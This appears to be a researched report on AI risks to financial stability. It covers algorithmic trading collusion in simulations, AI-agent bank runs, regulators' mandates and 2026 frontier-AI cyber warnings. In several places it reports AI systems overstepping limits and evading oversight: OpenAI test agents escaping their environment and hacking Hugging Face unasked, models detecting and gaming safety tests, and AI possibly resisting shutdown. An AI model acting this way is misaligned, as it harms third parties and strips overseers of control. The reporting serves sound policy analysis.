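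Switching off a faulty system might not help. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025), drawing on his research with Andreas Uthemann, warns that firms may depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down would cause more disruption than leaving it on. He also says AI systems could anticipate attempts to shut them down and adapt, which is similar to the fear that people could lose control of AI.

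Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, recently pointed to financial institutions' reliance on a small group of technology vendors for critical services, according to EconoTimes. This reliance is a vulnerability, but the claim that an AI supplier's failure could lead to a financial crisis has been argued, not demonstrated.

### Trading programs that learn to collude

Trading programs could also damage markets by learning to cooperate against everyone else. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether this could happen without anyone intending it.

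Their simulated market has two main AI speculators, which know an asset's true value before they trade. Some other traders buy and sell at random, and others respond only to the price. A market maker, who stands ready to trade with everyone, sets the price after seeing the orders. If the speculators compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which pushes the price towards the true value and leaves them little profit. If both hold back, they earn more in total. But each could earn even more, at least for one round, by trading heavily while the other held back.

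The speculators use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. In this version, called Q-learning, each program keeps a table with an estimate of how much profit every possible order would bring in every situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (latest profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the newest experience and ρ is the weight on future profits (0.95 in the main simulations). The program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time. The programs cannot communicate or identify whom they are trading against.

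Dou and colleagues measured collusion by comparing the speculators' profits with two benchmarks:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the programs earn as much as a perfect cartel. The programs earned more than competitive profits in two ways across a wide range of market conditions.

When there was little random trading and many investors responded only to price, the last price was a fairly clear sign of whether somebody had traded heavily. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade heavily after a large one. The heavy trading punished any failure to hold back, much like a price war within a human cartel.

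In noisier markets, the programs couldn't infer their rivals' trades, but they still learned to place smaller orders. Random trades sometimes caused large losses for a program that had placed a big order. The program then gave that strategy a very low estimated value and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. Lucky gains didn't have the same lasting effect, because the program kept using the strategy until its estimate came back down. All the programs therefore traded too cautiously, and each profited from the others' caution. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

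In both cases, stronger collusion left prices further from the true value and made the market less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price. Adding speculators weakened the effect.

In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues described the work as a qualitative proof of concept. All the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings, which made collusion easier, although they say this was not essential. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of earlier research on pricing programs, had found that some Q-learning results broke down when the market was noisy, and suggested that better learners might collude less. The "artificial stupidity" result answers the objection about noise but makes the one about better learners more pressing, since a rival with a better program could exploit such a mistake.

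Dou and colleagues reply that nobody would want to start an upgrading contest that wiped out everyone's profits. That seems to require a lot of restraint from trading firms, which compete hard to have the best technology. Better learning doesn't always prevent collusion, though. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two companies whose pricing programs used a newer learning method. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, they had also learned punishments that made it unprofitable to undercut the other for a single round.

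Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the Atlanta Fed conference about a related experiment in which algorithms set the price of a financial asset. The algorithms typically stopped learning before they reached competitive prices. He and his colleagues could easily describe what the algorithms did but found it very difficult to predict or explain. This would make it hard for a regulator to predict the effects of a new market rule.

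In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. This is a fair objection to the word, and perhaps to any suggestion of wrongdoing, but other investors would still face worse prices. Dou and colleagues consider the lack of an agreement part of the problem, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent.

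The evidence that AI traders can learn to collude comes from simulations. Dou and colleagues report Gensler's remark that high-frequency trading machines already cooperate without human input, but their experiments don't test that claim. They also note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, so the technique has at least reached real markets.

The claim that collusion could lead to a crisis is an inference. Distorted prices and poor liquidity would normally be a steady cost to other investors. They become more dangerous if a shock forces many people to sell at once, because each sale then pushes the price down further. Barr also worried that self-learning programs could discover how to manipulate prices, and said AI trading could create systemic risk, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

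### AI agents and faster bank runs

A bank promises to return deposits on demand but lends most of the money out for longer periods, so each depositor has more reason to withdraw their money when others are withdrawing theirs. Economists call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that an action becomes more attractive as more people take it. Researchers quoted in Axios' *How artificial intelligence could upend global financial stability* (2023) say that financial markets are full of such situations, and that they can lead to bank runs, hoarding of cash and fire sales.

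Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An AI agent could detect that another bank pays more interest, or that the customer's bank looks weak, and move the money immediately. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's warning that, if many customers had similar agents, a bank run could unfold within minutes. That would be too fast for banks to raise cash or regulators to step in.

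Suppose a bank holds enough cash to repay 15% of its deposits, and AI agents controlling 20% of those deposits withdraw them all at once. The bank must immediately borrow or sell assets. If it sells at a loss, other banks' holdings of the same assets fall in value, and agents may start withdrawing from those banks too. Danielsson expects the next crisis to be "faster and more vicious" because banks themselves use AI to manage their cash. A bank's AI could hoard cash because it predicts that other banks will do the same.

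Deposit insurance only partly protects against bank runs. It gives insured customers little reason to flee a weak bank, but they can still gain by moving their money to a bank that pays more interest. An AI agent that moved deposits only to earn a better return could contribute to a run even if no customer was afraid.

Mobile banking and social media greatly accelerated the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, but people made the decisions to withdraw. Barr said that large banks were now finding AI agents that tried to act in customers' accounts when the bank couldn't verify the agent or the customer's consent. He didn't name the banks or say how many incidents there had been. These attempts show that agents have reached retail banking, but they are a problem of identity and permission rather than mass withdrawals. A bank run driven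 by agents is still hypothetical, though the human precedent makes it plausible.

Barr asked for strict authentication, technical limits on what agents can do, and explicit consent for each action. The consent requirement could slow a run as well as prevent fraud, because a person would again have to approve every transfer. It would also remove some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

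### Could AI make a crisis less likely?

Some critics think Gensler is wrong and that AI could reduce herding. Institutional Investor's *SEC’s AI-Driven Market Risk Worries* argues that traditional quantitative fund managers already rely on the same few decades-old methods, and that this caused the 2007 quant quake. Deep-learning models adapt and differ from one another, so switching to them could make trading strategies more varied. In the ten-lender example, the lenders would already share a model, and AI would move them away from it.

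Foucault also told the Atlanta Fed conference that two funds running the same algorithm may reach different conclusions if they use different data, and that one online marketplace offers investors more than 4,000 datasets. He hadn't researched the question, though, and said herding could also increase because trading algorithms generate market data that other algorithms then learn from. Hariom Tatsat, a director at Barclays, was more worried about generative AI, because models from the same vendor could make the same errors. He recommended using several vendors.

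Both sides could be right about different firms. A hedge fund that trains its own model on unusual data may well add variety, but a hundred smaller firms that ask the same frontier model similar questions probably won't.

AI could also help firms and regulators manage risk. The policy brief *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* lists simulating large networks as one use of AI, which might help a central bank work out how one default would spread. Foucault expected AI to give investors more precise information and help banks choose and monitor the projects they finance. Cook thought that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability.

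The benefits may be smallest in the rare events that matter most. Kedrosky's team tested language models on seven lightly disguised episodes from financial history, from the Great Depression to the market scares since 2022. The models tended to overreact to trivial problems and underreact to serious ones. Foucault and his colleagues found a related weakness among US share analysts, who have become better at predicting company earnings in the short term but worse at predicting them several years ahead. The researchers connect this change to the spread of new kinds of data.

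AI could worsen or reduce herding, depending on how closely different firms' errors match, and authorities don't have the data to measure this well. The Financial Stability Board wrote in November 2024 that authorities had "an even more limited view" of AI use at less regulated firms, as quoted in Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024). AI use may matter most at those firms. Gensler and Bailey expected lightly regulated technology start-ups to adopt deep learning faster than large banks, and some financial activity to move to them as a result.

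## Why do financial regulators work on specific risks?

Financial regulators concentrate on specific risks mainly because legislators gave them specific jobs. Bank supervisors have to keep banks sound, and securities regulators have to protect investors and keep markets fair. Neither group has a legal duty to prevent human extinction. Regulators also have authority over only certain firms, follow procedures that require evidence, and use tools that work best on kinds of loss they have seen before.

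### Mandates and powers

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said at a roundtable in April 2026 that the Fed had spent the past year shifting its supervision towards "material financial risk" (*Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman, 2026). The Fed gives priority to problems that lead to a bank's failure, and she thinks about AI in a similar way. By this standard, an AI system deserves a supervisor's attention if it could cost a bank a lot of money, but a dangerous experiment at an AI laboratory would not unless it threatened banks.

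Concern about AI has grown within these limits. CNA reported that 87% of contacts surveyed for the Fed's November 2026 financial stability report named AI as a salient risk. They worried about cyberattacks, complex financing of AI projects and a broad fall in share prices if AI earnings slowed.

Regulators' powers are also narrow. A company needs a licence to run a bank and must register with the SEC to work as a broker, and regulators can then inspect its records, fine it or restrict its business. An AI developer needs no such permission to sell a model to a bank. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US banking agencies examine services that outside companies perform for banks, but it gives them no general authority over how a developer trains its models.

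Gary Gensler saw this as the central difficulty when he chaired the SEC. He told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that "most of our regulation is about individual institutions" (quoted in Rossow, 2023, *SEC's Gary Gensler Wants To Mitigate an AI-Driven Financial Crisis*). He called shared AI a "horizontal" problem because many institutions might rely on the same underlying model or data supplier. Updating existing rules wouldn't solve it if the model was at a big technology company that the SEC didn't supervise. Gensler had raised the matter with the Financial Stability Board and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the main US financial agencies meet. SiliconANGLE concluded from the same interview that several federal agencies might have to work on it together.

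### Evidence, costs and time

A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and explain its final decision. The SEC must also consider economic effects, and firms can challenge the rule in court. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule on the election of company directors because the agency had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects. Rossow quotes Gensler saying of a planned climate disclosure rule that he wanted one the courts would sustain, and that the SEC was working through the comments and the economics.

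These requirements favour action against well-documented harms. Economists can estimate the benefits of a rule against biased lending by comparing how often lenders reject similar applicants from different groups. For a rule against loss of control, they would need the probability of a catastrophe and how much the rule would reduce it. Carlsmith and his critics disagree widely about that probability, and a court might reasonably ask why an agency chose one estimate over another.

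Regulators' planning horizons are also short. The Oversight Council publishes a yearly report and receives a quarterly update on financial stability. The Fed's annual stress test covers just over two years, so the 2023 test could not have covered the crisis that Gensler expected in about 2028 or 2032. Regulators do sometimes look further ahead. Bank of England officials have considered how a fall in AI share prices might affect the United Kingdom if AI developers' debt grows as projected over the decade.

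### Tools for familiar losses

Financial regulators' main tools assume that somebody can estimate a loss in advance. Capital rules, for example, make a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. A simple estimate of the average yearly loss on a group of loans is:

expected loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of defaulted money the bank never recovers

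If a bank lends $1 billion and expects borrowers to default on 2% of it, and expects to recover 60% of the defaulted amount, its expected loss is $1 billion × 0.02 × 0.4, or $8 million. Capital has to cover losses well above this average, and records of past recessions show how large those losses can be. Nobody has comparable records for an AI agent that escapes human control. Extra capital could help a bank survive an AI-enabled fraud, but it would be of little use in a catastrophe that destroyed the economy the bank lent to.

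Stress tests are more flexible because the shock need not have happened before. Supervisors imagine a severe shock and calculate whether each bank would still have enough capital afterwards. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, says her staff are developing scenarios for AI investment and adoption that will inform these tests. In her letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she also mentions two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies against financial firms. But a stress test measures how well firms withstand a shock, so it can't help with one that no firm would survive.

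Examiners inspect banks directly and, according to Bowman, have discussed AI with them for nearly a decade. They can find out how a bank uses a model, but they will usually know much less about how the developer made it.

### The SEC's abandoned rule

On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive data analytics, a broad term that included AI, when dealing with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the SEC wanted to stop firms from using technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm but harm the investors. For example, a trading app could identify which alerts make people trade more often, so that the broker earns more while its customers might lose money.

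Even if the SEC had adopted the rule, it would have covered only part of what Gensler feared. It dealt with conflicts of interest between a firm and its customers, so hundreds of firms could have complied while relying on the same flawed model.

Industry groups objected. The IRI, which represents the retirement-income industry, said the proposal would impose broad, prescriptive burdens and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, effective 17 June.

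The SEC gave no reason specific to AI for the withdrawal, which left it without a rule after almost two years. In the notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025), it said only that it did not intend to issue final rules and that any future action would start with a new proposal. It withdrew 13 other proposals the same day, including ones on shareholder resolutions and the definition of a stock exchange. Nine days earlier, Paul Atkins, who had succeeded Gensler as chair, had told Congress that the SEC was "returning rulemaking to regular order", as quoted in Seward & Kissel's *SEC withdraws 14 proposed rules impacting investment advisers, investment companies and broker-dealers* (2025). The withdrawal therefore looks more like a new chair dropping his predecessor's agenda than a finding that AI creates no conflicts of interest.

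### Guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banking agencies issued guidance instead. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, which is the risk that a bank loses money because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The new guidance, described in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks develop, test, monitor and govern their models, including models they buy. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

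The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates. It does not apply to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers a traditional credit-scoring model, but not an AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends whether to approve the loan, although the agent could affect the same decision.

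Bowman defended the exclusion mainly on the grounds that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that fast-changing technology might need a different approach. She expects banks to use other risk-management and governance practices for these systems, in ways that encourage innovation. She also considers the guidance on outside suppliers vague and is working to simplify it. In July she added that requirements suited to a large bank with complex AI would not suit a small bank with simple uses, according to ICBA's *Fed’s Bowman says AI regulations should be tailored to bank size, risk* (2026).

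Commentators in *American Banker* disagree about the exclusion. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers must now work out the risks of AI agents for themselves. It cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, although few people used the technology in 2021. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the agencies, arguing that any fixed framework would soon be out of date, and notes that not using models also carries risk for banks.

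The exclusion matters less because the guidance isn't enforceable for any kind of model. The agencies say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe banking under general law. A chapter on AI agents would have shown banks what examiners expected, but it wouldn't have been binding. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. This was a sensible step towards better guidance, but banks were already using the technology.

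Fed Governor Michael Barr was uncomfortable with the general direction. In November 2025, before the new guidance appeared, he worried that the United States would "let that pendulum swing too far" and weaken its safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is the US body best placed to examine risks across agencies. Congress created it after the 2008 crisis to deal with systemic risk, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. It can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision, but a company that mainly builds AI models would not qualify.

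The Council first named the use of AI in finance as a vulnerability in December 2023. Its members were particularly concerned about systems whose results nobody could explain, which might hide biased lending decisions. Condon (2023), in *Janet Yellen is worried about AI’s potential threat to U.S. financial stability*, found few specific proposals in that year's report. The Council mostly advised firms and regulators to build their expertise and watch for new risks. Yellen, then Treasury secretary, pointed out that existing risk-management rules applied to AI.

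When her successor, Scott Bessent, presented the 2025 report, he described economic growth and economic security as the foundations of financial stability and moved away from labelling many sectors as vulnerabilities, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Oversight Council meets, prioritizes reducing burdens and technological risks* (2025). Minutes from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025) still list an AI working group among its four main areas of work. IANS's *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system* reports that Bessent told senators in February 2026 that the Council should encourage companies to reduce risks themselves before it recommended more regulation. At the same hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that financial innovation without safeguards could amplify shocks.

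Between March and May 2026, the Council and the Treasury held four roundtables with financial firms, technology companies and regulators. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council, argued that outdated regulation could make banks reluctant to innovate and that this reluctance could threaten stability. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) quotes her saying that the economy suffers when banks can't deploy tools that improve their security. Her argument is plausible for software that finds a bank's weak points before attackers do, but weaker for giving banks more freedom to use AI in trading, where faster adoption could increase herding.

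By July the Council was also discussing AI's effects on labour and capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). So the Council has brought together people who normally supervise separate industries, as Gensler wanted, but they have used the meetings mainly to gather views and promote AI adoption.

### Criticism of British regulators

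British regulators faced the opposite complaint from the one Skinner made. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (Treasury Committee, 2026). The MPs thought regulators were not "doing enough" about AI and were exposing the public and the financial system to harm, according to HFW's *AI in financial services* (2026). They accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach. They called for stress tests designed around AI and wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight by the end of the year.

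Breeden rejected the accusation in her letter of 1 April. In 2023, the Bank of England had issued principles on model risk that applied to any technology but deliberately covered features relevant to AI. It runs a survey of AI use every two years with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. It also works with the government's AI Security Institute on how frontier AI agents could threaten financial stability. With foreign authorities, it is developing simulations to find out when AI traders would herd and whether changing their objectives could prevent it.

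Breeden also said the Bank had not gone further because the evidence suggested that financial firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that created systemic risk. She expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly, and said the Bank "will not hesitate to act when justified".

Breeden's list shows that the Bank was active, but most of the items are research, monitoring and discussion. The MPs wanted regulators to impose more requirements before evidence of systemic risk emerged, while Breeden wanted to see that evidence first.

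The regime for outside suppliers shows how long the process can take. A 2023 Act gave the authorities power to oversee critical third parties, companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but oversight of the first four companies began only on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury chose British or European units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle.

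This partly answers Gensler's horizontal problem, because regulators can now deal directly with suppliers that many banks share. It met the committee's deadline for several large cloud companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Oversight also covers only the resilience of the services that the four companies provide to UK financial firms. Regulators can ask whether Google's cloud would keep working during an attack, but the regime gives them no general power to decide whether Google should train a more capable model.

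### The case for and against regulation by sector

Sector regulators have the advantage of knowing the industry they oversee. A bank examiner knows how problems spread from a failed payment or a wave of bad loans, which an AI specialist may not. Bowman wants supervisors to ask whether a bank uses AI for important tasks, how many employees have access to it, and whether it directly affects customers. The same model may summarise meetings at one bank and help decide who gets a mortgage at another, so a single rule for the model could be too strict for the first use and too lax for the second.

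Sector rules are also easier to enforce than the voluntary promises common in the AI industry. A bank that ignores a binding requirement risks penalties and restrictions on its business, whereas Anthropic was free to drop its pause commitments. Rules that cover any technology still apply when a new model appears. Breeden says regulated firms welcomed this flexibility, although firms would naturally prefer rules that leave them more choice.

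Financial regulators can also respond to frontier models when those models threaten the financial system. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that in August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, described cyber risk from frontier AI as the global financial system's "most immediate concern".

The main weakness of regulating AI by use is that some dangers are present in a model before any bank uses it. If developers accidentally train a model to hide its mistakes, each customer may receive the same defect. Hundreds of banks then have to look for it separately, without the developer's knowledge of the training process. Some dangers also arise with no customer involved. The OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, so there was no financial use of the model for a regulator to assess.

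Sector regulation can also leave gaps between agencies, and a change of leadership can reverse its direction, as happened with the SEC's withdrawal. A general AI regulator would also be subject to political change, but it could examine a model once, at the developer, and share the results with bank supervisors, who would still judge how each bank used it. The EU's AI Act and some US state laws already put duties directly on developers. The two kinds of regulation can work together, provided that bank supervisors don't treat checks on a model as proof that every use of it is safe.

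### The evidence dilemma

The dispute between Breeden and the MPs is an example of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

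Financial regulation has examples of both problems. The 2011 model guidance lasted 15 years, and Bowman complains that supervisors kept stretching it to cover technology it wasn't designed for. The other problem arose in October 2025, when a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Britain's regime for critical suppliers had been in force for nine months, but the Treasury had not yet brought any company under it. Earlier oversight might not have prevented the outage, but it would have given regulators a direct role in preparing for one.

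Waiting to act is more dangerous when people could not recover from the harm. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council after seeing how banks and markets failed together in the 2008 crisis. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, so the case for acting on incomplete evidence is stronger for existential risks, even though there is weaker evidence for them than for financial risks.

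Some measures ease the dilemma because they produce evidence at little cost. If surveys of AI use, incident reports or the Bank of England's trading simulations prove unnecessary, they are easier to abandon than a ban or a large licensing system. Regulators could also decide in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules, rather than start that argument after the evidence arrives.

However, waiting may not produce clear answers. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release safety tests have become less reliable because models more often detect the tests and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after a model's release, when banks may already depend on the model.

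## Why did banking regulators take up frontier AI in 2026?

Banking regulators took up frontier AI in 2026 because some models had become so good at finding software flaws that attackers could use them to threaten even banks that didn't use AI. Until then, regulators had mostly asked how banks themselves used AI.

### Mythos and the April meeting

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave large technology companies, JPMorgan Chase and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers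 had similar models.

The same day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure that the banks knew about Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the leaders of Citigroup, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo among those summoned. White House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

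Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence signalled a concern about systemic risk. The warning could otherwise have looked political, because the Trump administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time over a separate Pentagon decision. The Bank of Canada also met Canada's main lenders that week. In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury said in a joint statement that frontier models could already perform cyber tasks better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

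### The July warnings

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June. It announced the change on 7 July in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026), alongside a formal warning.

The ESRB was mainly worried that banks would have too little time to fix software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw often give the software's maker about 90 days to repair it before they publish the details. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but the ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) says a frontier model needs only minutes or hours. Banks can't install every repair, or patch, immediately, because a faulty patch can itself stop payments. If too many urgent patches arrive together,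 a bank has to leave some flaws open or test the patches less thoroughly.

Suppose a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in 400 causes an outage. It will have an outage about every two months. If the number of patches rises tenfold and the bank tests them just as carefully, it will have about five outages a month. If it cuts testing to keep up, it will probably have more.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), also published on 7 July, therefore warns that the flood of repairs could become a systemic risk even without a successful attack. Mozilla had fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered three scenarios:

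- In the best case, banks and their suppliers use AI to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. The financial system copes, but with constant strain and more dependence on a few AI companies.
- In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but an attack or emergency shutdown at a shared supplier disrupts many firms at once.
- In the worst case, attackers get much better models quickly and unfixed flaws pile up. Attacks could then hit several firms together and interrupt payments and trading.

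The two authorities disagreed somewhat about how capable the models already were. The ESRB said they could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems. The Bank of England was more cautious because the UK's AI Security Institute had tested them without active defenders, so success in those tests didn't show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended company. The Bank also used research on loss of control to help judge the danger to banks. It cited a finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly run without authorisation but not robustly.

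By 22 May, Anthropic had identified 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software and reported 1,596 to the software's maintainers. Candidates are only suspected flaws, so the total may include false alarms. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company's partners had separately found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, so security staff did have extra work.

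### The Hugging Face incident

Later in July, an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face provided evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI had been testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment with limited internet access. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that the models escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to achieve their test goal, although no one had told them to attack the company.

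Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected its data, and an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert two days later. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and admitted responsibility the next day. It later acknowledged that earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

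The agents had also attacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company then paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training runs on hold for longer, and introduced closer monitoring and stronger isolation for tests. It also found that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety policy, which required a pause in development. OpenAI said the new controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although the incident had made them more urgent.

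Anthropic and Meta then said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the government response to OpenAI came from outside banking. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and said it might have broken consumer protection and other laws. Alabama later opened an investigation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*.

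People who feared loss of control saw the incident as confirmation. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing company Apollo Research, told Kahn and Forlini (2026, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*) that no human had been in the loop and that the harm was real. The incident shows that agents can attack real companies without being asked, but not that they could do so unnoticed, since Hugging Face caught them, or that they could bring down a large bank. The agents also did not come close to permanently escaping human control.

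A bank's security team has to detect an attack, contain it and restore the damaged systems whether a criminal directs the attack or an AI agent starts it by itself. This is the main reason concerns about existential threats from AI and near-term financial risks overlapped on cyber risk before they overlapped on herding or bank runs.

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, replied to a newspaper article with the headline that humanity had lost control of AI. In his *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* (Bailey, 2026), he agreed that frontier AI was serious but kept to the financial side, discussing cyberattacks, outages and scams. He took no position on whether people could lose control of AI. He also called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before companies deployed them widely.

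### Bailey's letter to the G20

Bailey took this request to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of major economies, in a letter dated 28 August. Writing as chair of the Financial Stability Board, he warned that frontier AI could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He thought this could undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many financial firms depend on a few technology suppliers.

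Much of the letter gave the familiar advice that banks should fix flaws faster, prepare for several firms to fail at once and be able to rebuild important systems from nothing. But Bailey also asked governments to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority (Financial Stability Board [FSB], 2026). Banks don't normally release frontier models, so this request concerned AI developers. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* adds that Bailey believed many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing how companies develop, release and deploy these models.

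Sending this to finance ministers made sense because their governments can propose laws for AI developers. The Financial Stability Board, which can only make recommendations, said it was considering what it could do within its mandate and expertise. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that Bailey also argued that the risks would cross national borders. A country with strict release rules could still suffer attacks by people using a model released elsewhere.

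Rules on releasing models would have dealt with Mythos better than with the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic controlled the danger from Mythos by limiting who could use it. The attack involved an unreleased model during a test, so a check immediately before release would have come too late. Bailey's concern about development protocols could cover such a case, but someone would have to inspect what happens inside AI companies, as supporters of embedded evaluators propose.

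The US government had already tried to control the release of AI models. In June, an executive order from President Trump invited companies to give officials 30 days' access to models before release, but the order could not be used to create a compulsory licence. Kahn and Forlini report that officials still restricted exports of two Anthropic models later that week and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol. By July, the White House was reviewing a proposal for an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers. Financial risk was already one reason to supervise AI developers, and under this proposal the method of supervision would also come from finance.

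### What supervisors asked banks

Banks still had to do most of the practical work. On the day of the ESRB's warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), wrote to the heads of the large banks the ECB supervises. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she gave them until 31 October to submit a plan that set out staff, funding and dates. They had to explain how they would patch faster, improve monitoring, check suppliers and recover from attacks. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September to the following February.

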